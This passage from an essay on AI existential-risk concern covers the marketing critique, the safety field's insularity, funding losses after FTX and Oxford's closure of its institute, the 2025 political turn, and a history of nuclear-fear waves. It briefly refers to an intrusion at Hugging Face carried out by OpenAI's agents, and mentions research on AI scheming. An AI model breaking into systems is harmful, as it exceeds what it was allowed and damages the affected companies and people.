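Their account of the politics is even weaker. They credit the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with helping to move the AI-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking through their ties to Vice President JD Vance. But they also describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance faster. Sacks, who advises the same administration, also criticises the AI-risk agenda.

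### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Bareis and colleagues also say that powerful companies hype AGI to raise their value. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), similarly said that fear of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Transformer describes a version it calls safety-washing, in which executives warn that their models could be catastrophic and then say that they, as the responsible people, must build them first.

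*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) analyses the extinction argument using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between a statement's truth, the speaker's truthfulness and the rightness of saying it. The marketing charge is mainly about truthfulness, which is separate from truth, since an executive might exaggerate a real danger or sincerely describe one that does not exist.

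Bareis and colleagues base their claim that executives exaggerate the danger on the companies' incentives and influence. These show that executives could gain from exaggerating, but not that they do. The best evidence would be internal documents in which executives dismissed the danger they were announcing in public.

How companies treat alarming research is a weaker test. If any frightening news were good publicity, they would be keen to publish such research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there, perhaps the same person, said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

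These accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but they count against the simplest form of the marketing theory. They don't rule out a narrower form, in which companies publicize warnings about future superintelligence because these make them look powerful, and suppress findings about their current models that would make them look careless. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence against this, but a break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet.

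The critics also disagree about how the alarm affects regulation. *Nature* argued that it weakened the case for rules, whereas Bareis and colleagues complain that it led to new ones. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. Both criticisms could be right if rules about future catastrophes displaced rules about present harms. Companies would benefit only if the new rules cost them less than the ones they escaped, and a company that raised the alarm as marketing would be unlikely to want liability for a catastrophe.

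The main reply to the charge is that some people give up a lot to issue their warnings. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. An employee who resigns early may lose her unvested shares, and if her warning frightens investors, the shares she keeps also lose value. The more a person gives up, the less likely she is to be pretending, so resignations such as Coxon's count against the marketing theory.

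But a resignation is evidence about the person who resigns, and her former managers may still be exaggerating the danger. Resignations are also a biased sample, because someone who leaves an AI company after deciding the danger is overblown has no reason to tell a journalist. Sacrifices by the companies would be better evidence about their motives, especially if one withheld a profitable product for months while its rivals kept selling theirs.

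### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The fear of AI could be justified even if the critics are right that rich donors, self-interested companies and a small group with unusual values spread it, just as a surgeon who earns a fee for operating may be right that a patient needs the operation.

A social explanation of a belief gives the most reason to doubt it when people hold the belief on others' word, and very little when anyone can check the evidence. A patient relying on a surgeon's judgement, for example, would be wise to get a second opinion, because the surgeon's fee is a reason to trust that judgement less. In 2014 the case for AI risk consisted mostly of arguments and the reputations of the people making them. Published incidents and experiments have since given outsiders more to check, although nobody can directly observe the chance of extinction.

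Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre, argues that we should take the danger seriously even if we doubt the people warning about it. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, a principle he calls "big bang, low bar". Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing one heart attack, and Price says that, for the same reason, dismissing an extinction risk requires a much stronger case than investigating it.

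Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. The 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey is a million times higher. Even if bias had inflated that median a thousandfold, the risk would still be a thousand times the limit.

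An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand our attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an unarmed thief who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and come from leading scientists. That answers the objection only for people who trust the estimates, and Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look like knowledge. Price's argument still justifies investigating the danger, since that is how we would find out whether the estimates deserve any trust.

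It helps much less in deciding what to do next, because the low bar applies to remedies too. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Bostrom's argument for ubiquitous surveillance and policing to stop anyone from destroying the world. An authoritarian state could take over such a system and might keep power indefinitely, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

### A field outside the universities

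AI safety researchers built much of their field outside universities, which has affected how well outsiders can check it. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes what they gained and lost by doing so. Coefficient Giving also supports the community that Transformer criticises, which probably makes the criticism more credible, though Transformer's choice of sources may still reflect its position.

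Universities gave early researchers little reason to stay. David Krueger, a professor at Montreal, says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Universities can't afford the computing power to train the largest models, and doctoral students earn about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Non-profits could raise money from sympathetic donors and start work at once. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs one of them, Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too long in a field that changes so quickly.

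The community also trained people faster than universities could. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Personal contacts also save time in hiring. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told the publication Transformer that he has to vet strangers in a way that he doesn't have to vet people he already knows. Hiring this way favours people who already live and socialise with other members of the community.

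Researchers who left universities gave up some of the checks on their work, such as peer review. Peer review is slow and often poor in computer science, where some overworked reviewers leave the work to ChatGPT, but it does expose a paper to people outside the author's circle. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one branch of interpretability on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers, which would mean that a few people's opinions redirected many careers.

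Some researchers compare research on AI scheming to studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. They worry that a close-knit group of authors who expect AI systems to scheme could make the same mistake. They take the risk seriously and want better experiments, so the field could act on their criticism.

The field is also insular in its collaborations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and attributes much of its later direction to effective altruism. Its analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own camps. The subject matter doesn't require this division. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple definition of AI safety as work that aims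 to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would count as AI safety under this definition, but the definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

As the field grows, it is becoming less accurate to describe it as a closed community. Safety papers have multiplied at the leading peer-reviewed conferences, and interest among students is high. But growth outside the older network doesn't necessarily open it up, and its members still hold much of the money and many of the senior posts. Outsiders may also hear little from them. A reader commenting on Transformer's article thought that researchers who speak mainly to each other never learn to explain their work to anyone else.

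More fieldwork could show how these organisations make decisions, but researchers would need access, and people who worry about their jobs or grants may not speak freely. Fieldworkers may also struggle to get their results taken seriously. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety, AI ethics and neighbouring fields about interviews, surveys and other research on people. Technical researchers were more likely to undervalue such work and collaborated less across disciplines, largely because they knew little about the methods and found them hard to reconcile with their own.

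## Organisations that lost their money, host or political support

Between 2022 and 2025, existential-risk organisations lost a big donor, a university host and political support. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, which ended its charitable fund, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, and the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. If concern about existential risk is a passing fashion, organisations that suffer such losses should fold and their staff should drift into other subjects, but if it is lasting, most of the staff should carry on elsewhere, even though some organisations may close.

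### What FTX had promised

FTX started its Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Its experiments in giving money away quickly included an open call for applications and a scheme that let chosen outsiders make grants on its behalf. The fund reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. According to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), by 1 September the staff had committed over $160 million and the outsiders had promised more than $50 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million for all its causes in 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

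Much of FTX's money had been promised but not paid when the exchange collapsed that November. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, including William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, whose thesis had made the case for longtermism. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and expected many promised grants to go unpaid.

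Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim payments it made shortly before it failed. The largest documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the charity's British and American arms paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud for which Bankman-Fried was later convicted.

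Effective Ventures then decided to break itself up over the next year or two, making each project a separate legal entity. Peters and Hogwood would call this succession, since the projects were to continue without their parent organisation. The breakup should also make the movement sturdier, because a lawsuit against one project would no longer threaten the others.

### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement funder, but its assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, largely because the price of Meta shares had fallen. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause in most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy made exceptions for urgent requests, kept its existing promises, and still expected to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades.

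The pause ended around the turn of the year. By then the staff had ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX, by asking which of any two grants they would choose if they could make only one. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* estimates that 40% to 70% of its own past grants, by value, would have met the new standard. FTX's failure also hurt organisations that had never taken its money, because they now had to compete with its former grantees for funding.

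Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people whom FTX had not paid, and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for its creditors (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). Its smaller rescue grants included $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalise to examples they were not trained on. It spent another $753,162 on career transitions for individual grantees. Many of those people's projects had presumably ended, even if they stayed in the field. The rescue grants are a biased record of what happened, because they leave out everyone who applied unsuccessfully or gave up without applying.

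The long-term loss was much larger than the unpaid grants. Berger (2024) recalls in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The fund's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half.

Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of spending on a problem rises with the logarithm of total spending. If the total is F, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/F, so halving F doubles that value. A donor who reasons this way should give more when another donor leaves, whereas one who follows fashion would probably leave too. Open Philanthropy did decide to move towards catastrophic risks, but it moved slowly. Berger writes that its grants in this area had not increased much in 2023, when it mostly expanded its own staff.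 The big increases came in the next two years.

### Staff and reputation after FTX

On any reading of McAleese's counts, AI safety had more staff in 2025 than in 2022, so the field survived, but there is no count from 2023 to show whether it shrank first. The founding dates in his data suggest at most a brief interruption. The number of new technical organisations fell by less than a third in 2023 and recovered the next year, while the number of new policy and advocacy groups kept rising. If most founders had depended on FTX, the fall in 2023 should have been far steeper. But founding dates don't show redundancies at existing organisations, and finding out whether more than half of the affected staff were still working on the problem three years later would require tracing them individually.

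Effective altruism's reputation suffered more, at least among its own members. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after the crash, 43% were less satisfied, 53% were unchanged and 4% were more satisfied. Two-thirds of the less satisfied lowered their rating by only one point on a ten-point scale, and *FTX Community Response Survey Results* calls the overall drop "significant, but small". Trust in leaders fell more seriously, with over 30% reporting a substantial loss. Some of the anger was about missed warnings. In the discussion of the resignation letter, former employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm said they had left in 2018 after disputes over his management, and one had been told that leaders in the movement had heard about this.

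Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, found that a year after the crash, average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. Over the year, 39% of respondents had become less involved in the movement and 29% more involved. Yet only 4% had stopped all work on its projects and 3% had stopped donating. The most common change, reported by 31%, was to stop speaking of "EA" while continuing to promote its ideas.

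We would expect this if the scandal damaged effective altruism's reputation more than people's concern about existential risk. It also shows why counting self-described effective altruists could overstate how fast the concern faded. However, only 398 people took the survey, and the true losses were probably higher because, as Moss and colleagues point out, anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to answer.

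In an American poll, only 18 of the 233 respondents who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had come across it. The post that compiled these results, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, concluded that the collapse had not changed attitudes much overall. One reader objected that respondents were never asked about bad impressions. Another, who had gathered more data, saw a "clear and sizable deterioration" across several measures of the movement's health.

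The view that the concern is a fashion fits effective altruism better than it fits AI safety. Effective altruism lost some of its appeal, but AI safety, the field it had helped to create, kept growing. Researchers who no longer wanted to be associated with Bankman-Fried could stop calling themselves effective altruists without changing jobs.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, more than 18 years after Bostrom founded it. The philosophy faculty, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute does not seem to have closed for lack of willing donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on the institute finding people to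 hire. A hiring freeze would make such a grant very hard to use.

The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university said it had decided on the closure after one of its regular reviews of how to organise its research. It praised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Neither statement gave the cause of the dispute. The FTX scandal can't have started it, because the freeze came two years earlier.

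Many of the institute's best-known people continued to work on the same problems. Its AI governance researchers had already left in 2021 to form an independent charity, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom resigned from Oxford and set up a small research organisation, while Ord stayed at the university. But well-known researchers are the easiest to trace and the most likely to find another post, so their careers are weak evidence of what happened to junior colleagues whose contracts ran out.

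By 2024, many other organisations could host the institute's work on AI, but few would pay for some of the other subjects it had studied, such as why we see no sign of alien civilisations and what we can infer about humanity's future from our own place in history. A subject that depends on a handful of philosophers could easily disappear when their institute closes, even while AI safety flourishes.

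Fading public interest does not explain the closure well, because it came a year after the extinction statement, when far more people were discussing AI risk than in most of the institute's lifetime. But the closure also counts somewhat against the lasting-shift view. Frickel and Gross think an intellectual movement needs secure academic posts, and the field's most famous institute had not secured a permanent place at its university despite 18 years of research, a bestselling book and wealthy supporters.

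### The political turn of 2025

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its remit narrowed but still included catastrophic risk.

American officials were more hostile. In the same month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

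Both bodies survived, but by McAleese's estimates, made after the renamings, the British institute had more than seven times as many staff as the American centre. Leicht called the American centre "embattled" in 2026, when two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed to strengthen and fund it. Their draft bill, nearly 300 pages long, would also have introduced a national version of the strictest state laws on advanced AI. In return, it would have banned many of the states' own laws about AI development, which the AI industry had long wanted.

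We can't tell from the survival of these two bodies whether the concern is a fashion, because Downs expected public agencies to outlast public interest. Private groups are a better test. McAleese's list shows far fewer new policy and advocacy groups in 2025 than in 2024. The political climate may have put founders off, though the newest groups are also the easiest to miss. Existing groups were not short of money, since Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025.

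The opposition had money too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. By contrast, a protest at Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The company-interest explanation predicts a campaign like Leading the Future's, since the warnings had begun to produce laws that would cost companies money. But the industry was divided, since Anthropic funded the other side.

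Safety groups kept their political influence largely by finding allies. In 2025 they joined child-safety campaigners, trade unions, and left-wing and right-wing populists to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The alliance was powerful, but most of its members were not worried about extinction. Leicht thinks few of them would accept a law that protected people from catastrophe if it also overrode state laws. Several prominent safety groups rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft bill, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the bill's overriding of state laws and omitted its safety measures.

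This makes it hard to tell how much political support concern about extinction has on its own. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Legislators may have been responding to anger about jobs, children and data centres, and that anger could lead to laws that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

Official hostility did not last in its original form. By summer 2026, Leicht described American policy as an erratic licensing regime, "draconian at times", although the president had taken office promising to free the industry from restrictions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress began to seek out people they had previously ignored. Established groups were available to answer their questions, which is some evidence that these groups will last, but Congress listened to them because of what OpenAI's agents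 had done.

### Would the field have recovered anyway?

The field kept its largest donor throughout. Open Philanthropy could take on some of FTX's grantees because it still had billions of dollars, and because its assets regained about half of their losses by early 2024. They recovered in large part because Meta's share price rose, which had nothing to do with the merits of existential-risk research. The money also depends on two people, since Berger stresses that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and that Moskovitz and Tuna decide what to do with their own fortune. In 2024 their foundation withdrew from several smaller causes, which had received less than 5% of its annual grants. A similar withdrawal from AI would be much harder for the field to cope with than FTX's collapse, and nuclear security groups have already had to cope with losing major funders.

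AI also continued to improve. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after the Future Fund's team resigned, so the field lost a donor just as its subject became famous. Berger writes that continued rapid advances made him think it was more important to avoid bad outcomes from AI. This fits the evidence explanation. The advances also mean we can't credit the recovery to the organisations' own strength, because none has yet had to survive a major loss during a long period of disappointing progress in AI.

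Pandemic prevention lost the same donor in the same month, but had no breakthrough like ChatGPT to draw attention to it. In 2024 Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants were still less than a fifth of its AI safety commitments, and they grew quickly only later. This suggests that progress in AI helped AI safety recover sooner. The comparison is rough, because biosecurity may have had less to spend money on, and some of its later growth came from fear that AI would help people make biological weapons.

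The losses were also spread over two and a half years and affected different parts of the field. Researchers could move to charities and companies when Oxford closed its institute, and donors were still giving generously when Washington turned hostile. A crash in AI shares could wipe out donors' fortunes, company jobs and political attention at the same time, leaving displaced researchers with far fewer places to go.

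## Historical comparison: waves of fear about nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for the present concern about AI. Scientists were among the first to raise the alarm, and some warned that humanity might not survive. Public fear rose sharply three times between 1945 and the mid-1980s and faded each time. The movement against nuclear weapons has survived more than one long loss of public interest, which existential-risk research has never had to do.

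### The atomic scientists, 1945–1950

The first people to organise against the atomic bomb were scientists who had helped to build it in the Manhattan Project. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe a group of the project's scientists in Chicago who helped to put forward a report in June 1945. The report opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. Four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

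*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) traces the scientists' movement's entry into politics to a bill that the War Department released on 3 October 1945, which would have kept atomic research secret and mainly military. By the end of the month, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Many of them had worried about the bomb during the war, but they formed a national organisation only when Congress was about to decide on something that affected their work. McCarthy and Zald described older Americans joining the campaign for Medicare similarly late.

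Most members of the Federation of American Scientists were young working scientists. Some of the most eminent scientists, such as Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, already advised the government and did not join, though Albert Einstein chaired a committee that raised money. Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists* puts the whole movement at roughly 3,000 scientists, and the federation's *Our History* gives nearly 2,500 members by 1948.

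The scientists won their first campaign when the War Department's bill failed and President Truman signed a law in August 1946 that put atomic energy under civilian control. They lost the campaign they cared about most, for international control of the bomb, when talks at the United Nations reached deadlock. Drueding also blames lack of money and the hunt for communists. Edward Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, spent years under suspicion of associating with spies, although nobody proved anything against him. By 1950 the movement had practically shut down, just as the arms race it had predicted was beginning. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before.

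### Fallout and the test ban, 1954–1963

Hydrogen bomb tests set off the second wave. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in wheat and milk.

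In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It led to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. There were also new organisations for the public. Peace activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in the United States in 1957, and Russell helped to establish the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain. The American Student Peace Union followed in 1959 and Women Strike for Peace in 1961.

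The second wave was far larger than the first. Women Strike for Peace quickly brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities. The British campaign's marches to or from the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew up to 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. The share naming AI has never come close to that, even after it rose suddenly in autumn 2026.

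While the movement was still growing, Russell thought journalists were getting used to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and beginning to doubt its news value. So he helped to found a second group, the Committee of 100, to break the law in ways the press was sure to report.

Fear probably peaked with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In September 1963 the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. Activists had won much of what they had campaigned for, and American interest collapsed. The Student Peace Union's convention had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the union disbanded. By 1965, 16% of Americans named war as the most urgent problem. When Gallup asked people in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, only 2% mentioned nuclear war.

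The international movement was still growing after the American one had begun to shrink. Anti-nuclear marches at Easter drew about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 and half a million in 20 countries in 1964. By the mid-1960s the British groups were fading too.

### Why activism turned to apathy

Boyer first considers the most comforting explanation, that people stopped worrying because the danger had diminished. The superpowers agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, and 106 countries had signed the test ban by 1975. But the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban than in the five years before it. It also developed missiles that could each carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads, which the limit on the number of missiles did not prevent.

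He then examines two popular explanations and finds both incomplete. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called psychic numbing. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. But the bomb was just as terrible in 1960 as in 1970, and weapons makers had been powerful since the early 1950s, so neither factor changed enough to explain why activism rose and then fell.

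Boyer proposes five causes that did change:

1. **The risk seemed smaller.** Summits and treaties looked like progress, and relations between the superpowers really did improve.
2. **The danger was out of sight.** Tests had moved underground, the government played down civil defence, and television had little to film.
3. **Nuclear power offered a happier picture of the atom.** The United States had 37 nuclear power plants by 1973. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and answered no without mentioning weapons.
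4. **Strategy became specialised and reassuring.** A small group of experts developed the theory of deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The public could barely follow the details but took comfort from the conclusion.
5. **Vietnam and the New Left absorbed the activists.** The war was killing people every day, while nuclear war remained only a possibility.

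SANE's records illustrate the last cause. At a board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that disarmament needed attention but that Vietnam had to come first. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the New Left, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. These activists had moved to other issues. McCarthy and Zald expected this of people who support a movement out of conscience, and Downs expected it when a newer issue arrives.

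The older groups had also driven young people away. After a senator alleged in 1960 that communists had infiltrated SANE, its board barred them from membership, and its student branch broke away. The students then built a looser, more radical movement with little respect for the older groups.

Boyer does not measure how much each cause contributed. The order of events suggests the treaty mattered most at first, because the Student Peace Union disbanded almost a year before the major escalation in Vietnam. But in autumn 1963 students at the University of Wisconsin had switched to protesting against American involvement in the war, so the two causes overlapped from the beginning.

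Organisers couldn't easily restore the fear by reminding people of the facts. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a film of the suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards, but Boyer doubts the effect lasted. He compares it to drivers slowing down after they pass an accident, then speeding up again.

### Old images and new fears

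The historian Spencer Weart argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that people understood nuclear energy through images much older than the bomb, such as the scientist who meddles with forbidden forces, the ray that can kill or heal, and the ruined world from which a better one emerges. Some of these images came from alchemy and religion, and writers attached them to radioactivity soon after its discovery. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

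Familiar images help to explain why each wave of fear spread so fast and looked so much like the last. The 1950s films in which radiation produced giant ants and shrinking men retold an old story. But the images were also available in the quiet years, so they can't explain when fear rose. A fear that draws on old images may still be well founded. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1914, and they existed by 1945. Similarly, the fact that Samuel Butler imagined in 1863 that self-improving machines would cause human extinction is very little evidence about whether they could.

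### The freeze and nuclear winter, 1980–1986

Several of Boyer's causes had weakened by the end of the 1970s. According to Peace Magazine, radioactive contamination from power plants had made nuclear power frightening, the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups for other work, and Cold War hostility had returned. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote a short appeal for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Anyone could understand the proposed freeze, so it opened the debate to non-experts.

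The nuclear freeze campaign became the largest peace movement in American history. Up to a million people gathered in New York in June 1982, and voters approved freeze proposals that November in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983.

In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations in *Science* showing that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill the continents for months. This "nuclear winter" could starve people in countries that no bomb had hit, and it gave scientists a more specific explanation of how a war might lead to extinction. Longtermists still cite Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives, which comes from an essay he wrote about nuclear winter. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and found much milder cooling.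 Later models have again produced severe cooling and famine, but researchers still disagree about how much soot a war would send into the upper atmosphere.

By then the freeze campaign was losing strength. President Reagan had proposed a missile shield, won re-election easily in 1984 and opened talks with the Soviet Union. The freeze organisation merged with SANE in 1987, the year the superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how far the protesters influenced Reagan. Public attention then fell again, and *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the decades since as another long period of apathy.

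Unlike the decline in the 1960s, this one came with a fall in the number of weapons, from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. People therefore had much better reasons to lose interest around 1990 than in 1965.

### What remained between the waves

FAS barely survived the first period of apathy. It had about 30 local chapters in the 1950s and two in 1970, one of which became the Union of Concerned Scientists. FAS's annual budget was about $7,000 in 1969. Briggle credits the recovery to Jeremy Stone, who became its president in 1970 and was its only employee for five years. Membership rose by 450% between 1970 and 1974, so a capable organiser could evidently revive a group while most of the public was still uninterested.

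By 2004, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had come to depend on private foundations, which provided about two-thirds of its $3 million budget. Members' dues brought in only $125,000, or 4%. It had just over 2,000 members, slightly fewer than it reports for 1948. Foundation money helped protect FAS when the public lost interest, but left it vulnerable if a few funders changed their minds.

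The *Bulletin* is still published, and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Beard and Bronson think Pugwash did vital background work for the test ban, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. President Kennedy had predicted that perhaps 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and one of these, South Africa, later gave them up. It is hard to say how much the treaties limited the spread, since some governments may never have wanted the bomb.

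Arms control also became a profession, with jobs in government, universities and research institutes. Its members kept working on the problem after the marches stopped, although Boyer thinks the growth of specialised strategy helped to exclude the public. So by the 1970s the concern had an institutional base even though public attention to it had collapsed, much as Downs would have predicted.

### The loss of philanthropic money

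The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had funded work on international security since 1984. Its report *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* says that it gave just over $100 million to the nuclear field from 2015 to 2020. At the end of 2020 it decided to give a final $30 million and then stop. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says that a review had concluded the programme would not reach its ambitious goals in time. Neither account suggests that nuclear war had become less likely.

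*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put total private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. Roughly a third of that, about $15 million, came from MacArthur, which was leaving the field. Other estimates put MacArthur's share as high as 45%. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, planned to give around $10 million a year, so Toma expected a gap of about $5 million after 2023. She also predicted a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. Toma had long worked among nuclear funders and wanted more of them, but early reports support her concern. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees thought the nuclear field faced the most acute problems of all the fields MacArthur was leaving, because it was so small.

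The MacArthur Foundation was making its final grants when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the programme ended "at a sensitive moment", according to an evaluation for the foundation. In 2025 AI safety funders gave nearly twelve times Toma's figure for funding across the whole nuclear field.

The treaties have also weakened. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran only until 5 February 2026 and could not be extended. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists three conflicts involving nuclear powers in 2025: in Ukraine, between India and Pakistan, and over Iran's nuclear sites. It also describes a full-blown arms race, in which China is adding warheads and the three largest nuclear powers are modernising their missiles and other delivery systems. A concern can therefore be written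 into law and still lose influence decades later, if governments let the laws lapse and few people object.

### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin* has published a record of expert alarm since 1947. For its cover that year, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight means catastrophe. She chose seven minutes largely because it looked right. The editor moved the hands in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and the *Bulletin* has reset them from time to time since.

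| Year | Time to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Both superpowers have tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | More contact between the superpowers |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | Regional wars, and French and Chinese weapons |
| 1972 | 12 minutes | First limits on the superpowers' missiles |
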